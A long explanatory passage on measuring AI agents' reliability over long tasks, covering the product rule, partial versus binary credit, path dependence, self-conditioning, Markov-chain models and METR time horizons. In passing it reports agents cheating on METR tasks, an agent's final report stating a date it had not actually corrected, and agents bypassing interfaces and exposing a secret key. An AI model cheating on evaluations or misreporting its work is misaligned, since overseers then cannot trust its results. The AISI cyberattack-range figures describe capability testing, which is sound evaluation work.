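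| Step accuracy p | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point, but it removes nine errors out of ten, so the agent can complete about ten times as many steps before making an error. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is approximately −(1 − p), so the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Larger gains have much less effect at low accuracy. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.60 increases this length only from 1 step to about 1.4.

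Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. An agent needs a step accuracy of 98.9% to reach 50% success over 64 steps, 99.5% over 128 steps and 99.7% over 256. Each doubling of task length requires about half the accuracy gain of the one before, so accuracy on single steps would appear to level off while the length of task the agent can finish kept doubling.

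Neither assumption holds exactly. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy fell as a task went on, which makes long tasks harder than one would predict from accuracy on the first few steps. Recovering from errors makes long tasks easier. If an agent with a step accuracy of 0.99 repaired half of its errors, its effective accuracy would be 0.995, and the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time would double to 138 steps.

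### Full and partial credit on the same tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and emails, while new messages arrive. Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, and the grader compares the final state with all of them, in no fixed order, so that agents can take different routes. The binary score is the share of tasks with full credit, and the partial score is the average credit.

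The paper, published in June 2026, gives each model's partial and binary scores. A completed task adds the same amount to both, so the average credit on unfinished tasks is (partial − binary)/(100 − binary).

| Model and setting | Binary | Partial | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
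| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |

When both models can take several actions per step, GPT-5.5 earns slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but completes fewer tasks. The gap in completion is 5.2 points, with an unpaired standard error of 4.9 points on 108 tasks, so the change in ranking could be due to chance. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported a binary score of 21.2% and a partial-credit score of 53.3% for its developers' largest model. The model is just above Opus 4.8 on one measure and just below it on the other, and neither gap is large enough to rank the two.

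*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computation increases partial credit rather than completion, but its own figures suggest the opposite. Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5, and its partial score was 5 points higher and its binary score almost 8 points higher. Because these are different models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of computation.

*SaaS-Bench* shows an even wider gap between the two kinds of score. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the weighted credit but completed only 4 of 106 tasks (3.8%). The paper explains the gap with the product rule, by which an agent that passes each of 12 independent checkpoints with probability 0.95 completes the task only 54% of the time. Real checkpoint pass rates are much lower, so the paper calls near-zero completion mathematically inevitable.

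The product rule predicts far fewer completions than agents achieved on either benchmark. If Opus 4.8 passed each of 27 independent checkpoints with probability 0.548, it would complete about one OSWorld 2.0 task in ten million, but it completed about one in five. Checkpoints within a task tend to pass or fail together, and some tasks are much easier than others. As with pass^k, putting an average into the formula gives the wrong answer when the individual probabilities differ.

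The product rule's predictions also depend on what counts as a step. When Opus 4.8 could take several actions per step, it averaged 103 steps and 482 tool calls per task. At 99% accuracy, the rule predicts a 36% chance of success if that accuracy is per step and 0.8% if it is per tool call.

Extrapolating from short tasks to long ones is risky even with a consistent unit. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the original benchmark, where tasks take about 30 steps. On the newer benchmark, it averaged 190 steps with one action per step. If its step accuracy had stayed the same, it would have completed 0.835^(190/30) = 32% of those tasks, but it completed 18.5%. The newer tasks also differ in kind, so we can't attribute the shortfall to length alone.

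### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models carry out a 32-step cyberattack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the full attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, covers ten runs each of several models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 runs, making it the first model to finish any.

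Those three runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the six-step lead comes from the three runs that completed every step, which readers couldn't tell from the average alone.

The two figures also allow a rough test of the product rule. If every run ended at its first failed step, and all steps were equally hard, an average of 22 steps would imply a step accuracy of about 0.976 and a completion rate of 46%. An average of 16 steps would imply about 0.953 and 22%. The observed completion rates were 30% and 0%. With only ten runs per model, luck could explain both shortfalls, but the later steps may also be harder. Runs can also end without a fatal mistake, by reaching AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that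 limit.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. An earlier report in The Decoder gave 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, there would be a 37% chance of a gap at least as large as the one between the earlier version's 3 completions and the newer version's 6, by Fisher's exact test. All these runs are trials of a single task, so they are weak evidence of how the models would do on other networks.

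*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the same attack by nine milestones instead of 32 steps. If a milestone contains six steps, an agent that completes only five of them gets credit for five steps under step scoring but no credit under milestone scoring.

### Arguments for and against partial credit

Partial credit can distinguish between agents that almost never finish a task. Eleven models attempted all 106 tasks in *SaaS-Bench*, and none completed more than four. GPT-5.5 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro completed two each, but their checkpoint scores were 43.8% and 27.1%. Partial scores also tend to be less noisy, because a score between 0 and 1 never has a larger variance than a score with the same average that is always 0 or 1.

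The average number of steps completed also shows progress earlier than the completion rate does. Until Mythos Preview, every model had a completion rate of zero on The Last Ones, although Opus 4.6 already got halfway, with an average of 16 steps. That average is useful to an institute that wants warning of dangerous capabilities.

Easy opening steps can inflate the score. In *SaaS-Bench*, every model with results broken down by stage passed early checkpoints more often than late ones. An agent that passes the first five of a task's ten checkpoints and fails the rest scores 0.50. If the evaluator adds ten easy checkpoints to the opening and the agent passes them all, its score rises to 15/20 = 0.75, although it has done the same work.

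The weights matter in the same way. In the employee example, lowering the laptop's weight from 4 to 1 and raising the salary's from 3 to 6 would raise the score from 0.75 to 0.90. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong. Equal weights are also a choice, since they treat a welcome message as no less important than a salary.

Weights are even harder to interpret when checkpoints depend on one another. One *SaaS-Bench* task, worth 33 points, requires the agent to register a client company and then record its invoices and payments. Claude Opus 4.6 registered the company's contact person instead and attached the financial records to her. It lost 10 points for this one mistake: 1 for the customer check, and a total of 9 for four later checks that searched for records under the company's name and found none. Opus 4.6 still scored 8, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 6, which had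 both registered the company correctly.

A fixed list of steps can also penalise a valid alternative approach. Checking only the final state avoids much of this problem but can overlook how the agent got there. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface on about a third of tasks. One agent uploaded a software project but exposed a secret key in it. The check can also leave out part of the goal. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route earns full credit. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* instead uses attack trees, which record what each step depends on and allow for branching paths.

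Sometimes nobody knows the route to a task's goal in advance, so there is no obvious list of steps to count. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) describes one example, Zero Energy, a simulated network with no intentionally planted way in. The models' only objective was to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

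These results don't show how close Sol came. The success rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A fault in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Partial credit may also reward work that is useless until someone finishes it. An attacker who completes 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones has not reached the protected database. In office work, a person can often take over a half-finished task, but they have to know which parts are right. On an expense claim in *SaaS-Bench*, Opus 4.6 earned 0.80 after dating a bill 19 March instead of 20 March. It detected the error during the trial and opened the bill to correct it, but the wrong date remained, and its final report gave the date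 as 20 March. A colleague would have had to check the whole claim to find the error.

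## How earlier steps and attempts change later ones

Opus 4.6 noticed the wrong date on that expense claim. Forty-one steps later, it ticked the bill off in its to-do file, and its later steps relied on that entry. This effect of earlier steps or attempts on later ones is called *path dependence*, and the product rule does not account for it.

An early choice determines which pages, files and replies an agent sees next. Its mistakes also stay in its context, the text the model reads before each response, unless the scaffold removes them. Some mistakes also change things outside the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent, one by renaming an account and the other by sending a message to the wrong person. An agent can rename an account again, but it usually can't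 take back a message.

An error may do no visible harm for some time. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) counts the links between a wrong step and the first later step that uses its result. In the benchmark's target mix, the next step typically exposes the error in 20% of tasks, and only the final check exposes it in 15%. An agent that notices its mistake in time may repair it, so path dependence can also raise the success rate.

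### Three agents with the same step accuracy

Three hypothetical agents each get 95% of their steps right on 20-step tasks. The first has an independent 5% chance of failing each step. The second makes no errors in 90% of its trials and fails half the steps in the other 10%. The third makes errors at the same rate as the first and just as independently, but repairs 80% of them before it finishes, so only 1% of its steps are left with an error.

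| Agent | Step accuracy | Trials free of error | Trials that end correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 95% | 0.95^20 = 36% | 36% |
| Clustered errors | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Scattered errors, 80% repaired | 95% | 36% | 0.99^20 = 82% |

All three have the same average step accuracy, so the product rule predicts 36% for each. The share of error-free trials can vary even more than the table shows. With 95% step accuracy, it can range from 0%, if every trial contains exactly one error, to 95%, if 5% of trials fail at every step and the rest at none.

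Repairs also change the number of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one. If the 60 extra operations are all failed attempts, step accuracy is 25%, even though the agent may have completed the task.

### One model, three very different runs

In one *SaaS-Bench* task, worth 28 points, an agent has to process an employee's grievance across several applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted it three times and earned 0, 6 and 19 points. In the 6-point run, it got through the personnel records and then stalled. In the 19-point run, it also recorded both expenses and created all three follow-up tasks. It failed to set up an event but went on to the work that didn't depend on that event.

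The paper attributes such differences to *bifurcation points*, where a small difference in sampling sends the agent down another path. The agent may open a different application first, read an ambiguous field differently, or keep retrying a failed operation. Because the number of steps is limited, a dead end uses up steps that the agent needs later. The paper describes an agent that spent 50 steps of the grievance task on an unfamiliar form for training events.

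The expense claim shows a similar split. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in its three runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. The nine runs average 0.31, but none scored between 0.10 and 0.70. Intermediate scores are possible, since GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 in its only run.

These cases fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers found the forks by reading trajectories afterwards. A direct test would restore the environment and the agent's context to just before a suspected fork and to just after it, and run the agent many times from each point. If the scores varied as much after the fork as before, the fork would not be the cause. Trials on SWE-bench Verified also diverged early, but most of those forks didn't change the result, since a fork matters when one of its branches is hard to leave.

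The paper rules out the environment as a cause of the variation because the software restores the same data before each run, but this doesn't control how quickly pages load. The paper also reports that scores vary most on tasks that use several applications, but only 7 of the 106 tasks use just one, so there are few single-application tasks for comparison.

### Adding numbers with the plan supplied

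Sinha and colleagues studied path dependence in a much simpler setting, asking whether models fail at long tasks even when they don't have to plan or supply any knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the prompt names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), it only has to carry out the steps.

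A turn counts as correct if the model changes the total by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. A single mistake therefore makes only that turn wrong, not all the later ones.

The team tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

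Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. This could be because the context grew longer or because it contained more of the model's own errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. They describe this decline as sharp and plot it as curves for each model instead of giving a single figure.

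Larger models solved the length problem but not self-conditioning. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was correct, but they too became less accurate as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Turning on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode made a bigger difference, keeping accuracy at turn 100 stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The team suggests two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in their context. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make the model work out each turn afresh.

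Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, because the last total is all it needs for this task. An agent usually needs more of the history than that.

### What self-conditioning does to a score

Self-conditioning can't reduce the share of trials that are free of error. For any agent,

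P(no errors in n steps) = a₁ × a₂ × … × a_n,

where a_i is the accuracy at step i in trials with no errors so far. This holds whether or not the steps are independent. Self-conditioning begins only after an error, when such a trial has already dropped out of the calculation. It therefore can't explain why Qwen3-32B's error-free runs ended so early, although the effect of length can.

If an agent errs at 1% of steps until its first error and at 5% afterwards, 0.99^100 = 37% of its 100-step trials are free of error, the same share as if the rate had stayed at 1%. But its average step accuracy is 97.5%, from which the product rule predicts only 8%. Self-conditioning still lowers partial credit, and it can lower completion on tasks where the agent can repair its errors.

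### Tests in other settings

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, looked at which part of a long task goes wrong. He gave a ledger of 400 records to a compressed version of Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers, copy a code, and say whether the code had appeared before. The model's earlier answers stayed in its context.

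The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's earlier answers so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true value came before each new record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

The model made no further errors after the change under the rule Sinha and colleagues use, because it kept adding one, but every later line was wrong under Serval's rule, which compares the counter with the true count. The choice of rule matters just as much when the model makes the errors itself. With irrelevant text before each record, the counter's error rate was 0.7% per step up to the first error in a run, but 63% of all lines had the wrong count.

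The error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.2% to 1.1% per step late in the ledger. Self-conditioning does not fully explain this, because Serval still found an increase when counting only steps with no earlier error of any kind, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. However, those are very few errors, and the late steps were also harder, since a code can repeat after 300 steps only once 300 steps have passed. For codes that repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second.

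Reasoning may not always prevent errors from spreading. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than without the draft, even when it correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft. Those results cover only cases in which the model recognised the error, and these may have been easier puzzles.

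An agent's error may remain in the environment as well as in the context. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from altered histories without an environment. Its experiments change the agent's record and the state of the environment separately. As the title states, removing an error from the record does harm if the error remains in the environment. For example, an agent that no longer sees a mistaken payment in its history has no reason to reverse it.

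Experience with errors can even help agents recover from later ones. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, but some types of error are also easier to recover from. Agents that recovered from one such error would be likely to recover from another even if they had learned nothing.

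Recent models still score lower on tasks with more dependent steps. On one group of tasks in *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short tasks. Its score fell less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of earlier errors from the difficulty of connecting more steps.

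### A Markov chain for agents

A Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, can model an agent's dead ends and repairs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, by Tran-Truong and Le, fits such a chain to agents' trajectories. Software describes each step by features such as the type of tool and any error code, then groups similar steps into states such as planning, calling a tool or retrying. Success and failure are *absorbing* states, which a trial never leaves.

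The probabilities come from counting. If the trajectories leave state i a total of c_i times, and c_ij of those moves go to state j, then

estimated probability of moving from i to j = (c_ij + 1)/(c_i + m + 2),

where m is the number of states other than success and failure. With five such states and 30 moves out of 100, the estimate is 31/107 = 29%. A move that never occurred gets 1/107, or 0.9%, because a small set of trajectories can easily miss a rare move.

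An invented chain with two ordinary states shows how the model handles recovery:

| From | To working | To stuck | To success | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Stuck | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |

Let a be the chance of eventual success from "working" and b the chance from "stuck". Then

a = 0.10 + 0.80a + 0.10b and b = 0.30a + 0.60b,

which gives a = 0.80 and b = 0.60. If a stuck agent could never return to work, a would be only 0.50.

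For larger chains, the same calculation uses matrices. Let Q hold the probabilities of moving between ordinary states, and let R hold each state's probability of moving straight to success. The chances of success within d steps, one for each starting state, are

(I − Q^d)(I − Q)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each state. In the example, an agent that starts out working spends 8 steps working and 2 stuck on average, and 8 × 0.10 = 0.80. With a limit of ten steps, its chance of success falls to 54%.

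The model assumes that the present state is enough to predict the next step. Self-conditioning violates this assumption if the states don't record earlier errors. An agent calling a tool after ten errors would then be in the same state as one calling it after none. To test the assumption, Tran-Truong and Le also fit a chain that uses the last two states, and calculate

Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁).

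ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the one-state and two-state versions, which measure how well each fits the data, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free probabilities. A positive Δ favours the one-state version. With five ordinary states, the one-state version has 30 free probabilities and the two-state version has about 150, so Δ favours the two-state version only if its log-likelihood is higher by more than 120.

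A further check compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success, but it can miss dependence on earlier states. On 15 sets of artificial trajectories in which the next state depended on the last two, this check rejected none, while the test with Δ rejected all 15. A chain can therefore predict how many steps agents take to succeed even when it misdescribes how they move between states.

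Tran-Truong and Le validated their model only on artificial data. On seven sets of trajectories held back from fitting, the predicted and observed success curves differed by at most 5.3 percentage points, but a Markov chain generated those trajectories. They leave tests on real trajectories from SWE-bench and τ-bench to later work. Until someone runs those tests, the model is more useful for estimating how much recovery would help than for predicting a real agent's success rate.

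### Accuracy at late steps

Accuracy at a late step depends on whether it is measured over all trials or only those that reach the step. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.90 and stops at its first error. It passes step 10 in 90% of the trials that reach it, but in about 35% of all trials (0.90^10). In *SaaS-Bench*, the grader checks every checkpoint whether or not the agent got that far, and the most common failure is a record that the agent never created. The lower pass rates at late checkpoints therefore don't show that agents become worse at individual steps.

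Counting only the trials that reach a step creates the opposite problem, *survivor bias*. Suppose an agent's step accuracy is 99% on the easy half of its tasks and 90% on the hard half, and any error ends the trial. Its average accuracy at the first step is 94.5%. After 20 steps, 82% of the trials on easy tasks are still running but only 12% of those on hard tasks are, so average accuracy at step 21 is 97.8%. The agent seems to improve with practice, although its step accuracy on each half of the tasks is the same as at the start.

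Evaluators can avoid survivor bias by starting every trial at the late step from a correct state. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) describes a programming benchmark, SWE-Milestone, that compares two ways of working through a project. The agent either starts each milestone from a reference version of the code or continues with its own. If it does worse on its own code, the difference estimates how much its earlier work lowered its performance on later milestones. The comparison is imperfect because an agent may have built a valid design that differs from the reference.

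Accuracy from a correct start measures how well an agent would do if someone checked and corrected its work after each milestone. It overestimates how well an agent would do alone, because the agent would then build on its own code, which may contain errors.

### Retries that are not fresh starts

Pass@k assumes that every attempt starts afresh. In use, an agent that fails often tries again in the same conversation, with its failed attempt still in the context and its changes still in the environment. Its later attempts may then be more or less likely to succeed. For an agent with a success probability of 0.5 on a task, the chance of success within three attempts could be any of these:

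| What happens after a failure | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Fresh start, as pass@3 assumes | 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% |
| The old attempt misleads the agent, and each retry succeeds 20% of the time | 1 − 0.5 × 0.8² = 68% |
| The error message helps, and each retry succeeds 70% of the time | 1 − 0.5 × 0.3² = 95.5% |
| Each retry succeeds 50% of the time, but 40% of failures do damage that rules out success | 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.045 = 69.5% |

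In the last case, an agent with unlimited attempts would still eventually succeed only 71% of the time, because some failures, such as a refund paid to the wrong customer, can't be undone.

For small models, starting over often works at least as well as trying to learn from a failed attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared the two approaches in code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Models that saw their previous program tended to write nearly the same one again. Asking them to explain the failure first helped, but the smallest model still scored 6.1 points lower than it did with fresh attempts. The largest model did equally well either way, but used 2.5 times as much text when it had to explain the failure.

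Agents that use tools have a similar problem. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, but notes that clearing the context removes the information about what went wrong. In an experiment described in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, agents repeated the failed call most often after the failure was deleted from their context, because without the error message they had no reason to try anything else.

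An agent can succeed less often on second attempts even if the failed first attempts did no harm. Suppose it succeeds with probability 0.9 on half of its tasks and 0.1 on the rest. It succeeds in 50% of first attempts but only 18% of second ones, even with fresh starts, because most of the tasks it retries are hard. Measuring the effect of a failed attempt therefore requires comparing retries with fresh starts on the same failed tasks.

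To measure retries as people use them, an evaluator can treat the whole sequence of attempts as one trial. The agent gets its usual number of retries and its usual context, without a reset between attempts, and the grader judges the final state. The evaluator then resets everything and repeats the sequence. These trials are independent of each other, so the formulas for pass@k and pass^k apply to them.

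Some agents deliberately carry lessons from one attempt to the next. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents returned three times to each of 185 tasks they had previously failed, with up to two full attempts per visit. Agents that kept lessons from their repairs solved 18.9% of the tasks on all three visits, compared with 9.7% for agents that only retried. The paper calls this measure pass^3, but the 18.9% can't be compared with a pass^3 from three fresh trials, because each visit allows two attempts and the agent carries lessons from one visit to the next.

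## Success rates and the length of the task

An agent that can go wrong at any step should succeed less often as its tasks get longer. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, uses this decline to express an agent's results as a length of time instead of a percentage. An agent's *time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent is predicted to complete at a rate of 50%, or another stated rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents usually finish much faster than people do.

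### From trials to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones takes eight hours and involves making a program 30 times faster at testing trading strategies.

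METR first gives each task a length by timing people with relevant skills as they attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.3 hours. Leaving out failed attempts makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are. When METR has no successful attempt to time, a researcher estimates the length. Most of the longest tasks have estimated lengths, since METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

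The agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with results for new models. Each trial counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the threshold for success at a level that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for trials in which the agent cheated, and how they count those trials affects some models' horizons, including GPT-5.6 Sol's.

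Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. An agent that can do one task in a family can probably do the others, so METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks then has a total weight of 16 × 1/4 = 4.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve to each agent's results:

predicted success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the task's human time, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program chooses the values of h and β that maximise

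Σ w × [S × log(p) + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)],

where the sum covers all tasks, w is a task's weight, S is the agent's observed success rate on it, and p is the rate that the curve predicts. The model is closely related to the ones that NIST recommends, but it takes the logarithm of the human time as a task's difficulty instead of estimating the difficulty from the agents' results.

METR then reads the horizon off the curve. Solving the formula for t gives

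horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 50% horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h = 2 hours and β = 0.8, the 80% horizon is 21 minutes.

For the 95% interval, METR draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then trials of those tasks. It fits a new curve to each such sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The January estimates include these:

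| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

The figures for the newest models in the table are probably somewhat too high. METR's fitting program contained a penalty on steep curves, and removing it in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In a research note written after the correction, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon The Decoder reported as at least 16 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks is longer than 30 hours, so there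 is little data on where a very capable agent's success rate drops to 50%.

Comparisons between models are more precise than the intervals suggest, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend, a doubling about every seven months since 2019, than in the value for any one model. But the trend also depends on the tasks. When METR moved to the larger suite, the estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

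### What one number leaves out

Two agents can have the same 50% horizon but different success rates at every other task length. Suppose both have a 50% horizon of two hours, but β is 0.6 for one and 1.2 for the other. The first has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and succeeds at 30% of eight-hour tasks. The second has an 80% horizon of 38 minutes and succeeds at 16% of eight-hour tasks.

A 50% success rate at a given length can also mean that the agent solves every task half the time, like agent A, or half the tasks every time, like agent B. Real agents fall in between. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third in every trial, about a third in none, and the rest in some. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds a similar pattern in METR's data for 26 models. In 83% of the pairs of a model and a task,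 the trials either all succeeded or all failed. If tasks of the same length were equally hard for a model, the fitted curves would predict about 60%.

Sometimes the curve fits badly. The original study gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. It solved none of the tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Only 14 tasks were one to four hours long, so the pattern may be due to which tasks the suite happened to contain.

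The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for the models hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

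A horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. METR also warns against assuming that an agent can take over any task shorter than its 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Estimating the length of tasks an agent can complete at that rate requires an assumption about the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

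### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler curve with only one parameter. It assumes a constant *hazard rate*, which means that an attempt that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of human time. The success rate is then

2^(−t/h),

so it is 50% for a task of length h, 25% for one twice as long and 12.5% for one three times as long. Ord compares h to the half-life of a radioactive substance. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

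This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, as if the task consisted of 60 independent one-minute steps, each with a 98.85% chance of success. Dividing the hour into six ten-minute steps, each with an 89.1% chance, gives the same result.

The horizon at any success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the web version of the essay, gives about one seven-hundredth for 99.9%.

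Ord finds that this curve fits METR's data about as well as the logistic one, with one fewer parameter. A constant hazard rate predicts that a model's 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considers close enough to the predicted third given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues report ratios of four to six across their models, and random noise alone should put some models below 3.1.

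The results of the people who attempted METR's tasks depart even further from a constant failure rate. Their success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours and still above 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant rate predicts 0.4%. Ord gives 6.25%, which is the value for 6 hours, so the gap is much larger than he states. He suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may combine people of different ability.

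### A rate of failure that declines

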